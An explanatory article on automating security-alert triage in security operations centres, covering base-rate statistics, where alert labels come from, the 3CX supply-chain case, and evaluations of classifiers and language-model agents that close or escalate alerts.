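# Automatic labelling of security alerts and the risks of a model learning from its own labels

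## Alerts, triage and the meaning of a label

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks. Much of its work is reading alerts. A detector, which may be a hand-written rule or a statistical model, raises an alert when activity looks suspicious. Someone then decides whether to close the alert or escalate it for investigation. Practitioners call this first decision triage.

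Most alerts are harmless, and a large organisation's detectors can produce far more alerts than its staff can read, so SOCs increasingly let software do part of the triage. Some use classifiers that learn from analysts' past decisions. Newer systems use large language models, which can search logs for evidence before giving a verdict. When the software closes an alert before any analyst sees it (auto-closing), it also records its verdict as a label, such as "benign" or "malicious". The next classifier learns from these labels. A system that learns from its own labels may therefore learn its own mistakes and become more confident in them, and the mistakes are likely to go unnoticed if nobody reviews the closed alerts.

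### One alert, from detector to closed ticket

In *99% False Positives*, a study of how SOC staff judge the alerts their tools send them (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), a manager at a British security provider describes a recurring alert. One of the provider's customers sells drop tables, apparently a kind of fold-down side table. "Drop table" is also the command that deletes a table of data in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Attackers try to slip such commands into web forms, a technique called SQL injection. One detection rule looks for the words "drop table" in network traffic, so it fires every time the customer sells one.

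Such an alert takes much the same path in most of the seven SOCs that Alahmadi and colleagues studied. It goes to a SIEM (security information and event management system), which gathers alerts, logs and background data such as vulnerability scan results, and can combine related alerts into one. An analyst then opens it and tries to work out what happened, for example by checking whether the activity is still going on or which processes were running on the server. Many SOCs keep a playbook that sets out the steps, but the interviewees thought that a sound verdict depends above all on knowing the network. An analyst who knows what this customer sells can close the ticket at once, where another might spend a while on it.

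Triage is usually done by junior analysts. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe a common division of labour in which tier 1 does the triage, tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 hunts for hidden threats and does forensic work. Escalated alerts therefore get a second look, but closed ones may not, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, so an attack dismissed at tier 1 can continue unseen.

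Escalating an alert does not guarantee that anyone will act on it either. In 2013 attackers stole customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A new $1.6 million detection product had raised an alarm about their malware, and Target's SOC in Bangalore passed it to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The product could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues think this choice is common, because frequent false alarms make most SOCs unwilling to let a tool act alone.

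### False positives, benign triggers and failed attacks

The furniture alert was a false positive in the loose sense, since nobody attacked anything. Some interviewees distinguished between false positives and benign triggers. Strictly, a false positive is an alert with no real security event behind it. A benign trigger is an alert whose rule matched exactly what its author meant it to match, although the activity was legitimate. A clear example is a rule that correctly finds an outdated, vulnerable version of Java, which the organisation keeps because an old system needs it. Two careful people could label the furniture alert differently, because the words "drop table" really were in the traffic, but the alert's title, SQL injection, was wrong, and the manager called the rule a poor one.

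The study's title comes from a lead analyst who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of these were benign triggers, so the number does not measure how badly the detectors work. It is also one person's estimate. In the researchers' separate survey of 20 practitioners, one reported a single real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, another reported 50 legitimate alerts in every 200, and 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives. The researchers recruited through senior contacts, five of the seven SOCs were in Britain, and only two survey respondents used machine-learning tools. The study is therefore better evidence about how analysts reason than about these rates.

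Two security operations centres (SOCs) could give the same alert different labels, each following its own rules correctly. Analysts at firms that monitor other companies' networks tend to escalate freely, because they fear looking incompetent if they miss something. Some SOCs judge staff by the number of tickets they close, which encourages them to close alerts rather than escalate them. Missing context also affects how analysts interpret alerts. One team investigated a surge in unusual network traffic until it learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anyone.

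The best count of alert volume comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 115.6 million alerts from the network monitoring tool at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, covering 1,329 days between April 2018 and July 2022. The tool raised about 134,000 alerts a day up to August 2020 and just under 25,000 a day from December 2020. In the later period, an automatic system dealt with 45% of the alerts by blocking their sources. That left about 13,800 a day for a SOC with nine members, or roughly 1,500 each. The count excludes alerts from software on individual computers, so the full load was higher.

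Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts of the later period by cause:

| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| True attack (the attacker got in or did damage) | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt (malicious, but it failed) | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

The attempts, mostly network scans, do not always fit a "benign" or "malicious" label. A failed scan is hostile, but an analyst can usually ignore it. Yang and colleagues warn that a classifier that learns to call such alerts malicious may raise even more unnecessary alerts, while labelling them "benign" puts attack patterns in the same class as ordinary activity. The sorting also showed that the most persistent "attacker" among the blocked addresses, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system.

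### Why rare attacks make error figures hard to read

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) analysed the statistical problem that attacks this rare create. He started with the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test that gives the right answer for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who wrongly test positive greatly outnumber the sick. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare the disease is when estimating that chance.

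Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in 10 records. So 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion. Let I stand for "this record belongs to an intrusion" and A for "the detector raises an alarm". Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is real:

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

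Suppose the detector examines 1,000,000 records, 20 of which come from intrusions. If it catches all 20 and raises a false alarm on only 1 harmless record in 100,000, it raises about 10 false alarms, and two-thirds of its alarms are real. At a less optimistic false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, and only 2% of its alarms are real. The detection rate matters much less. Cutting it from 100% to 70% in the first case lowers the share of real alarms only from 67% to 58%.

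Axelsson expected operators to start ignoring all alarms if most of them were false. The evidence came from power stations and paper mills, because nobody had yet run such experiments on intrusion detection.

Axelsson called the second half of the argument the fallacy in reverse. Nearly all the records a detector doesn't flag are harmless, however good or bad the detector is. A detector that never fired would leave a million records unflagged, and 99.998% of them would be harmless. Axelsson saw no cause for concern in this, but it becomes a concern when a SOC uses the same kind of figure to decide whether it can trust software to close alerts.

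Suppose that a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, 50 of which come from attacks. A model closes 6,000 as benign and escalates the rest:

| | Attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 5 | 5,995 | 6,000 |
| Escalated | 45 | 3,955 | 4,000 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of attack alerts that the model closed, which here is 5 out of 50, or 10%. The false omission rate is the share of closed alerts that were attacks, which is 5 out of 6,000, or 0.08%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 99.92% of the closed alerts were harmless, even though the model dismissed one attack alert in ten.

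Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a worse guide than either. This model is right on 6,040 alerts, an accuracy of 60.4%. A model that closed every alert would be 99.5% accurate but miss every attack. Even a low false omission rate needs a baseline for comparison. Closing 6,000 alerts at random would give a rate of 0.5%, which also sounds small, but would dismiss about 30 of the 50 attack alerts.

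The SOC would not see most of this table. It knows that the model closed 6,000 alerts, and its analysts can work through the 4,000. It cannot know the 5, and therefore the 50, until somebody examines closed alerts or an attack comes to light in another way.

The false negative rate also depends on whether one counts alerts or attacks. The later Illinois data had 1,114 true-attack alerts from three attacks, and a single attack set off 1,101 of them. A model that wrongly closed only the other 13 alerts would have a false negative rate of 1.2% by alerts, but it would miss two of the three attacks.

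### Where a label comes from

Each of these rates compares a label with the truth. In their notation, Ndichu and colleagues give each alert a ground-truth label and a separate analyst-assigned label, and they allow for alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. A working SOC has only the recorded verdicts, and how much it can trust them depends on where they came from.

In the furniture seller example, an analyst who checks the order and closes the alert without seeing a model's verdict produces an independent label. If a model proposes "benign" and the analyst approves it, the result is a ratified label, which carries the analyst's name but may reflect little of the analyst's judgement. If the model closes the alert with no human decision, the result is a model label. If the customer discovers weeks later that someone did steal its data, and investigators trace the theft to that alert, the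 later outcome supplies another label, which is also independent provided the investigators did not rely on the model's verdict. A ticketing system that stores only "closed, benign" makes the analyst's own finding, the approval and the model's closure look identical, so anyone who trains a classifier on those tickets cannot separate them.

Later outcomes are the best evidence of whether an alert was labelled correctly, but a SOC gets very few of them. The forensic reports from the Illinois centre cover 227 successful attacks in 20 years, and where the recent reports gave dates, the investigation took 53 days on average. Eleven of the attacks happened in the years the alert data covers. The SOC found seven of these through network alerts and the other four through account holders or other parties and tools. A breach can prove that an alert was real, but a few months without any sign of an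 attack do not prove that it was harmless. Yang and colleagues accept that their "unknown" alerts may include attacks that the SOC missed.

Researchers can partly avoid the problem by using staged attacks. Tsegai and colleagues replayed recorded activity in which the attack events were already annotated, then checked each alert against those events, so the labels did not depend on an analyst's opinion. However, they counted any alert without a match as benign, so "benign" was still partly a default label.

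People's independent verdicts can also be wrong. An analyst may lack facts the verdict depends on. A customer's network diagrams can be classified, for example, and one person Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed said that an analyst may never see them. An analyst who reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason may misjudge the next similar alert.

### The 3CX alerts of March 2023

The gap between label and truth was unusually visible in the case of 3CX, whose desktop application handles voice and video calls. The company claimed 600,000 business customers and more than 12 million daily users, according to Axios' *Thousands of companies vulnerable in supply chain cyberattack* (2023). Attackers had planted malicious code in the application, so customers received it in software that carried 3CX's own digital signature. Mandiant, which investigated the breach, attributed it to hackers working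 for the North Korean state, as Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack* reports.

On 22 March 2023 the security company SentinelOne (2023) began to see a spike in detections of the 3CX application's behaviour. Its product stopped the altered installers from running and quarantined them by default. *3CX Supply Chain Compromise*, an alert from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the same date for the earliest antivirus detections. The detections were correct, but for about a week many of the people who saw them thought they were wrong. Customers wrote on 3CX's forum that their security software had removed the application. TechTarget reported that the moderators appeared to attribute this to a mistake by SentinelOne and told customers to raise it with their security vendor.

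3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, told The Register that the company had not ignored the warning. In an email quoted in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), he said 3CX had run its application through VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with many antivirus engines. The scan came back clear, so "we considered the SentinelOne alert a false positive". The company checked again a few days later and got the same result. Galea also said that 3CX had not acted on the first antivirus warning immediately because it receives so many, according to SC Magazine's *Impact of 3CX supply chain attack still examined as company admits gaps*. The security firm CrowdStrike published its findings on 29 March, and Galea said 3CX understood the extent of the breach only once it had CrowdStrike's full details.

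3CX's first guess, that the warning was false, was reasonable. If most warnings about calling software are false, then by Axelsson's arithmetic a single warning probably is too. But the company checked its guess poorly. SentinelOne's product had reacted to what the application did when it ran, which a scan of the file may well not reveal. A clean scan of a newly altered file is weak evidence that the file is safe. A second scan by the same service could easily repeat the first one's error, so it gave 3CX more confidence but very little new information.

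People reached the March verdict without a triage model proposing it, yet it stood for a week until a later outcome overturned it. The correction reached 3CX because the attack became international news. A SOC that closed a 3CX alert as a false positive that week and never reopened the ticket would still have a real detection recorded as harmless. A classifier trained on that record would learn from the wrong label as if it were correct.

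## Classifiers that learn from analysts' past decisions

A SOC can train a classifier on its closed tickets. Each ticket pairs a description of an alert with a decision, and a learning algorithm can search thousands of these pairs for patterns that predict the decision from the description. This is called supervised learning. The facts in the description, such as the type of alert or the machine involved, are the features, and the decision is the target. The trained classifier scores each new alert, and software closes those that score below a threshold chosen by the SOC.

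These classifiers learn to predict what an analyst did with an alert, not whether an attack occurred. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, describe a classifier at Sophos, a security company that monitors other organisations' systems. It predicts whether an analyst will put an alert into an "investigation", a file on one security event that goes to the customer with suggested remedies. Any alert that analysts leave out is immediately labelled "benign". If analysts habitually dismiss the traces of some kind of attack, a classifier that also dismisses them will be scored as correct.

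Even careful analysts produce confusing labels. *Alert Classification to Reduce False Positives in Intrusion Detection* (Pietraszek, 2006) gives the example of an intrusion that sets off three alerts, two of them very similar. The analyst overlooks the first of the similar pair and marks the other two as hostile. This matters little to the investigation, because the analyst has still found the intrusion, but the training set now contains two similar alerts with opposite labels. Analysts' standards also shift over time, and *REFINE* (2026) treats this as a more fundamental problem than short staffing.

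### From ALAC to Microsoft's guided response

In 2004, Pietraszek, then at IBM's research laboratory in Zurich, proposed training a classifier on an analyst's feedback. The system, ALAC (Adaptive Learner for Alert Classification), learned if-then rules that an analyst could read and check. One rule labelled an alert false if ALAC had classified nothing as an intrusion in the past minute and there had been other recent alerts of the same type and about the same target. Such rules depend on earlier classifications, and Pietraszek warned that if the first alert in a chain got the wrong label, the system would miss the linked alerts too.

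ALAC had two modes. In recommender mode, the analyst saw every alert with a suggested label. In agent mode, ALAC could discard alerts that it confidently classified as false. Pietraszek warned that if the classifier began to label every alert as false, the analyst would never see those alerts, and they would never become the training examples that could correct it. ALAC therefore sent the analyst a random share of the alerts it would otherwise have discarded. In the tests, shares below 10% led to too many errors, while shares well above 50% saved the analyst little work.

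With the share set at 25%, ALAC discarded more than 60% of the false alerts from a simulated military network and 38% of those from a real corporate network. It misclassified about 2.6% and 0.65% of the true alerts respectively, and roughly half of these mistakes would still have reached the analyst. However, true alerts were unusually common in the tests, making up 20% of the first set and 28% of the second. Pietraszek also had data from 20 customers of IBM's monitoring service, in which an average of 12 out of 3,896 alerts a day (0.31%) were true. Data like that gives a classifier far fewer attacks to learn from.

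*DeepCASE* (van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets analysts label many sequences of security events by examining a few. It considers each event together with up to ten earlier events on the same device within a day. A neural network estimates which of the earlier events matter, and the system groups similar sequences into clusters. An analyst examines about ten sequences from a cluster and can give the whole cluster the highest risk level found among them. Later sequences that match the cluster get the same label automatically, and those that match no cluster go to a person.

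Van Ede and colleagues tested this on 10.5 million events from 20 organisations, using the recorded risk levels in place of an analyst's answers. They built clusters from the first month of data and tested them on the next four. DeepCASE classified 86.72% of the later events automatically and reduced the analysts' workload by 90.53%. Out of about 6.1 million events, it rated 47 below their recorded risk level. Eight of these were attacks, which it downgraded only to "high", so analysts would still have seen them. Another 35 got the lowest rating, which analysts ignore.

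One label can cover many events, though. In the first month, 238 of the 1,642 clusters mixed risk levels, and these held a third of all clustered sequences. The largest cluster contained about 584,000 sequences, so one wrong verdict on it would mislabel hundreds of thousands of events.

Microsoft's guided-response system covers many more organisations but leaves the decision to people. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes how it learns from the grades that customers' analysts give to incidents, which are groups of related alerts. The grades are true positive, false positive and benign positive. A benign positive is close to what the SOC staff in Alahmadi and colleagues' study called a benign trigger. The classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose predictions the system combines.

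Across 12 regions, the classifier had an average precision of 0.87 and recall of 0.86. Precision is how often the model was right when it assigned a certain grade, and recall is the share of incidents with that grade that it identified. Customers see only recommendations above a confidence threshold meant to make 90% of them correct. These cover 41% of incidents.

For one region, Freitas and Gharib compared the model's predictions with the customers' grades in detail:

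| Customer's grade | Model: true positive | Model: benign positive | Model: false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 929 | 170 | 50 |
| Benign positive | 62 | 4,748 | 45 |
| False positive | 66 | 221 | 2,869 |

Freitas and Gharib describe the most serious error, grading a true positive as benign or false, as rare, at 2.4%. That is 220 of all 9,160 test incidents. The false negative rate, which counts those 220 as a share of the 1,149 true positives, is 19%. The table includes incidents where the model was not confident enough to make a recommendation, so the rate may be lower among the recommendations that customers saw. Most of the other errors involved the benign-positive grade, which Freitas and Gharib attribute to the lack of a standard definition.

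They also divided the data into training and test sets at random, keeping the proportions of the grades equal, so the model could train on incidents that happened after the ones it was tested on. Any incidents from the same wave of attacks would probably be split between the two sets, which would make the results look better than they would be on new attacks.

Freitas and Gharib released GUIDE, a dataset of a million graded incidents from 6,100 organisations over two weeks. The grades, which they call "ground truth", are the customers' verdicts. *HESP* (2026) measures how far the grades depend on who gave them. The uncertainty about an incident's grade is 1.50 bits, compared with 1.58 if the three grades were equally likely. Knowing only the organisation removes 1.03 bits, or about two-thirds. Several large organisations give every incident the same grade.

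Some of this may reflect real differences between networks, but giving every incident the same grade looks more like a habit or a default setting. Microsoft's classifier uses the organisation's identity as a feature, so it can do well partly by learning how each customer tends to grade. The grades also don't show which incidents are most urgent. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (2026) needed expert reviewers to add separate priority rankings for 499 of the organisations.

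### How AACT uses past decisions

Sophos's AACT closes alerts by itself in a working SOC. Ndichu and colleagues count it as a real deployment, whereas some of the other triage systems in their survey ran only in simulations. AACT is based on the idea that the best predictor of an analyst's next decision is how analysts recently handled similar alerts. It treats two alerts as similar if they are in the same category, meaning they report the same kind of behaviour, or if they involve the same entity, such as a user account or machine, at the same customer.

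The main features are rates. Suppose an alert of category c arrives at time t. AACT looks back over a window of δ days and takes the alerts of that category that both arrived and received a decision within the window. Let I be the number that analysts put into an investigation and N the number they closed without one. The investigation rate is then:

r(c, t, δ) = I / (I + N)

AACT calculates this rate over 1, 7 and 30 days, for each customer and for all customers together. It leaves out alerts still waiting for a decision. Turcotte and colleagues also tried a 60-day window but dropped it because it closely tracked the 30-day one.

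The following made-up figures for one customer's "unfamiliar sign-in" alerts show why several windows help:

| Window | Alerts with a decision | Investigated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| 7 days | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| 1 day | 8 | 6 | 75% |

Over the month these alerts look like noise, but the past day suggests an attack may be under way. AACT calculates similar rates for each entity in the alert and keeps the highest, because Sophos's experts advised that one recently suspicious account was enough reason to investigate. It also calculates how often analysts labelled similar alerts malicious. Eighteen of its 29 features are rates of these two kinds. The others include the time since the category last appeared and the number of entities in the alert.

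The rates let AACT adapt without frequent retraining. AACT learns how much weight to give analysts' recent decisions about an internet address, and new decisions enter its counts within five minutes. A classifier that learned the addresses themselves would soon be out of date, because an address may be dangerous one week and harmless the next.

If a category has no past decisions in the window, the formula gives 0/0, and AACT sets the rate to 0. A new kind of alert therefore gets the same rate as one that analysts have always dismissed. The feature for the time since the category last appeared may help the classifier tell the two apart. Turcotte and colleagues suggest that it would be more principled to start from a prior estimate and adjust it as decisions come in.

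The researchers developed the classifier on six months of data containing 1,202,868 alerts, of which analysts had investigated 161,886. An earlier version of AACT had already closed 728,834 of the alerts. They removed these from the training data so that the model would not learn from its own verdicts, which left 474,034 alerts. They chose gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before.

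They always trained the model on earlier alerts and tested it on later ones. A random split would have let it train on information from after the alerts it was tested on. Its features count past decisions, so a training alert from June could contain information about how analysts had handled a test alert from May. Attackers also change their methods, and a random split would have trained the model on examples of new methods before testing it on them.

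With a threshold of 0.5, AACT recognised 78% of the alerts analysts had investigated. It would have closed the other 22%, which is far too many, so automatic closing needs a lower threshold. Turcotte and colleagues found one at which AACT removed 34% of the alerts and wrongly closed 1.5% of those analysts had investigated. Including the alerts AACT had closed earlier, the reduction was about 74%. The most influential features were the customer's own investigation rates for the category. A simple rule based only on the 30-day rate across all customers also did fairly well, but less well than AACT.

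### Six months of automatic closing

Over six months of live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them before any analyst saw them. Its false negative rate was 1.36%, which Sophos's experts considered acceptable because analysts make more mistakes when they have more alerts to read.

To estimate the share of closed alerts that analysts would have investigated, Turcotte and colleagues had AACT send analysts a sample of the alerts it was about to close. The sample represented each category equally so that a few common categories would not dominate it. The analysts' decisions also provided new training examples of alerts they would otherwise not have seen.

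Because the sample represents each category equally, an alert from a common category stands for many more closed alerts than one from a rare category, and should count for more in the estimate. Turcotte and colleagues do not report whether they made this adjustment or how large the sample was, so it is hard to judge how precise the 1.36% is.

The rate also measures disagreement with analysts, so if an analyst dismissed a real attack in the sample, AACT's decision to close that alert would count as correct. AACT's interface normally shows analysts the model's score and the main reasons for it. If analysts also saw scores for the sampled alerts, their verdicts were not independent of the model.

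Most of the wrong closures probably did little harm, because in all but two cases the same security event set off other alerts that AACT passed to analysts. People reported the two missed events afterwards, and Turcotte and colleagues traced both to alerts that analysts had mislabelled. AACT may have missed more events, since the count could not include attacks that nobody noticed.

Wrong labels can affect AACT through its training data and its live rates. Customers usually report wrong labels, and Sophos corrects them before it next trains the model. But AACT updates its live rates almost immediately after each decision. If an analyst wrongly dismisses an alert, the rates for similar alerts drop within minutes, and AACT may close those alerts before anyone notices the error. Turcotte and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experienced analysts, and more to a verdict that several analysts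 have reached than to one analyst's repeated verdict.

They also compared AACT with DeepCASE on public data from the Austrian Institute of Technology, which contains 2.7 million alerts from staged attacks on eight test networks. DeepCASE was a poor fit for Sophos's own data, where one alert often involves several users or machines. The "simple rate" in the table is the share of a category's recent alerts that were malicious:

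| Method | False negative rate | Alerts removed |
|---|---|---|
| AACT | 9.0% | 95.5% |
| Simple rate | 12.4% | 95.5% |
| DeepCASE | 33.0% | 89.7% |

AACT's false negative rate is higher here than in live use partly because the researchers kept the threshold at 0.5. The simple rate did almost as well as AACT, which suggests that these alerts, which came from only three detection tools, were easier to sort than those in a real SOC.

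DeepCASE's poor result was largely due to alerts it did not score. On average, it left 8,558 of the 127,152 test alerts unscored, either because its confidence was too low or because they matched no cluster. Of these, 6,389 were malicious, and Turcotte and colleagues counted them as missed. Among the alerts it did score, DeepCASE detected 93.2% of the attack alerts, compared with AACT's 91.0% on the full set. DeepCASE is designed to send unscored alerts to a person, so a SOC would have closed those 6,389 alerts without review only if it treated unscored alerts as harmless.

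### When closing an alert costs less than reviewing it

Sophos sets AACT's threshold by the false negative rate it can accept. A SOC could instead weigh the consequences of a missed attack against those of an unnecessary investigation. These are not equally serious, as *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) points out, so the threshold should reflect the difference.

Let p be the probability that an alert comes from an attack, R the cost of reviewing it, and M the cost of missing an attack. Reviewing the alert costs R, assuming that the reviewer will recognise an attack. Closing it costs nothing if it is harmless and M if it is not, so the average cost of closing is p × M. Closing is cheaper when p × M < R, which gives the rule:

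close the alert when p < R / M

If a review costs $25 and a missed attack costs $50,000, the SOC should close an alert without review only when the chance of an attack is below 25 / 50,000, or 0.05% (1 in 2,000).

The threshold depends heavily on the cost of a miss. If nine out of ten missed alerts belong to attacks that another alert will reveal in time to prevent the loss, the average cost of a miss falls to $5,000 and the threshold rises to 0.5%. Reviewers' mistakes also raise the threshold, because a review is worth less if it may not find the attack. If reviewers overlook one attack in five, the original threshold would rise to 0.0625%.

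Pietraszek's tests of ALAC used a much higher threshold. They gave each true alert 50 times the weight of a false one, which corresponds to calling an alert false when the chance that it is true is below about 2%. Pietraszek had no actual costs to base the weight on and chose it because it gave a good balance of errors. A 0.05% threshold would need a weight of about 2,000.

A rough calculation for AACT shows why the harm from a missed alert matters. In the data used to develop it, analysts investigated about 13% of alerts. If the live alerts were similar, then with a 1.36% false negative rate AACT would have wrongly closed about 5,700 of the 1.9 million alerts it closed, or 0.3%. This is six times the 0.05% threshold, but it doesn't necessarily mean Sophos closes too many alerts, because not every alert that analysts investigate is an attack, and nearly all the missed alerts belonged to events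 that AACT caught through other alerts.

The rule works only if the model is calibrated at very low probabilities, meaning, for example, that about 1 in 2,000 of the alerts to which it gives a probability of 0.05% really are attacks. Suppose a model gives 10,000 alerts a probability of 0.02% each. The SOC expects two attacks among them, costing $100,000, and closes the alerts to avoid $250,000 of reviews. If the true probability is 0.2%, about 20 will be attacks, costing $1 million. Measures based only on ranking won't reveal this error if the model still ranks the alerts in the right order. Checking such a low rate directly takes thousands of independently labelled alerts.

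Errors in analysts' labels make calibration harder. If analysts overlook one attack in ten at random, the model's estimates will be about a tenth too low, which changes few decisions. If they always dismiss one kind of attack, the model will estimate its probability as close to zero, however common it is. If they wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 harmless alerts as malicious, even the safest alerts will seem to have a 0.1% chance of being attacks, and a SOC that closes only alerts below 0.05% will close none.

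AACT's training data adds a further distortion, because removing the alerts that AACT had closed raised the share of investigated alerts from 13% to 34%. A model trained on this data will tend to overestimate how often analysts investigate alerts, especially the kinds that AACT usually closes. The error is on the side of caution, but it is one reason the SOC cannot simply compare AACT's score with R / M. Another is that the score estimates how likely an analyst is to investigate, while the rule requires the probability of an attack.

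Pietraszek noted that getting calibrated probabilities is "not always easy" and developed a method that does not need them. It combines two versions of a classifier, one more likely than the other to label an alert as true. If both give the same label, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it can pass the alert to an analyst. In Pietraszek's experiments, leaving 10% of alerts undecided reduced the cost of misclassification by up to 87%, though the SOC would still have to pay for someone to review those alerts.

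## Language models that investigate alerts before labelling them

A language-model agent chooses what to look up for each alert, whereas a classifier such as AACT calculates the same 29 features for every alert and turns them into a score. The agent is a large language model connected to software that can run searches. It reads the alert, runs a search and uses the result to pick the next one. When it has enough evidence or reaches its search limit, it returns a verdict with written reasons and usually a confidence between 0 and 1.

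An agent can start work without training on a SOC's old tickets, so analysts' past mistakes do not directly shape its verdicts. But it sees only the evidence it searches for, so it can miss a record that would have changed its verdict.

### One investigation, search by search

Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, describe an agent they built while working as junior analysts in a university SOC. One alert reported that a computer on the university's network had contacted a server used to control infected machines. The agent confirmed the contact in the network logs, then looked up the server's domain name on VirusTotal, where 17 of 95 engines flagged it. It found the computer's internal address in a second log system, identified the device from the address records, and found its owner in the staff directory. The agent concluded that the computer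 was probably compromised and recommended isolating it.

On another ticket, the agent wrongly called the traffic malicious. The alert was for a possible SQL injection that used the word "REVERSE", and the agent relied on the alert's title and VirusTotal's reports about the sender. It could have inspected the traffic, but did not do so until the researcher handling the ticket told it to. The traffic was a request for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its filename, and the agent changed its verdict. This was the same kind of false match as the furniture seller's "drop table" alerts.

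Banstola and colleagues handled eight tickets twice, once by hand and once with the agent, and report that the agent cut the total time by about 40%. However, they were testing their own tool, and they already knew each ticket the second time they handled it. The agent cut the total time by 56% when they used it second, but the two methods took almost the same time when they used it first.

A more controlled test shows how much the searches matter. For *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025) invented an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour" and paired it with half an hour of logs from a web server under attack. In their system, a language model chooses from a short list of database queries and adds keywords for a text search, and ordinary software runs the searches. The model then summarises the results, and a final step returns "malicious",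 "benign" or "uncertain", or requests one more round.

Without these searches, the models had only the alert and a short overview of the network logs. None of the four models called the attack malicious in any of its 100 runs. Most answers were "uncertain", although Gemma 3 answered "benign" every time. With the searches, the models called the attack malicious in 81% to 100% of runs and benign in at most 4%. The searches found 286 failed logins to one account.

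The test used one easy attack, repeated many times, and the instructions listed repeated login failures among the things to look for. The most successful model, GPT-5-mini, also answered "uncertain" on every run with harmless logs, so it would not have closed any false alarms.

### Five methods on the same 1,247 alerts

In October 2026 Tsegai and colleagues published ALERT-BENCH, a larger test in which agents must find the evidence themselves. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a test network into Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts. Of these, 225 came from a staged attack, in which the attacker mostly probed a web server for hidden directories and weaknesses. For each alert, the agent could search for related alerts, follow an address or user name through the logs, count events, and look for unusual patterns.

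The researchers compared five common ways of organising the work, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and answers in one pass.
- ReAct makes up to five searches, using each result to choose the next.
- Self-Consistency runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict.
- Self-Refine investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict.
- Chain-of-Verification investigates, then writes and answers checking questions before revising its verdict.

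Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, did best but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. Self-Consistency missed 54.2%, and Chain-of-Verification missed 70.2% even though it processed more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt. Direct-Prompt raised almost no false alarms, but about 8% of the alerts it closed were attacks, compared with 18% if alerts had been closed at random.

The logs usually contained enough evidence to justify escalating the attack alerts. A SOC that ran all five methods and escalated an alert whenever any of them did would have caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts (88%), but it would also have escalated 143 false alarms.

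### Why the agents closed real attacks

Many of the wrong closures followed searches that found nothing. ReAct closed 98.6% of the attack alerts for which none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% of those for which at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

An empty result shows only that nothing matched that search. The agent may have chosen the wrong machine or time window, or the attack may have left no trace beyond the alert itself. None of the five methods checked whether it had searched enough before it closed an alert.

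Because most alerts are harmless, treating an empty search as evidence that an alert is harmless usually gives the right answer. Across the five methods, 937 of the 1,148 closures made after finding no records were correct. The other 211 alerts were attacks, and they accounted for more than a third of all wrong closures. Some of these alerts may have been harder, since an attack with few related records is difficult for any method to recognise. But when Direct-Prompt and ReAct both found records for the same attack alert, they escalated at similar rates. ReAct did worse overall largely because it found no records more often.

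Asking a model to review its own work made the verdicts worse. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. Most of the changes turned closures into escalations, and false alarms rose from 8 to 65. In 74 of the 95 changes, the model retrieved no new records and reinterpreted the evidence it already had. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 verdicts but made 132 correct ones wrong, and its review reduced the number of attack alerts it caught from 121 to 67.

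The methods also required no more evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, although a wrong closure usually does far more harm than a wrong escalation. The agents made about the same number of searches before either verdict. With four of the five methods, they had found fewer records when they closed an alert than when they escalated one.

### A separate challenger and judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system, AIDA, to address these failures. Its investigator, challenger and judge are language models with different instructions. The investigator searches the logs and proposes a verdict, citing its evidence. The challenger then looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict and for important gaps. It sees the evidence but not the investigator's reasoning, which makes it less likely to repeat the same error. The judge makes the final decision or orders another round of searches.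 To close an alert, the judge needs either an explanation of why the activity is harmless or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing it. Ordinary software runs the searches and records whether each one succeeded, found nothing or failed.

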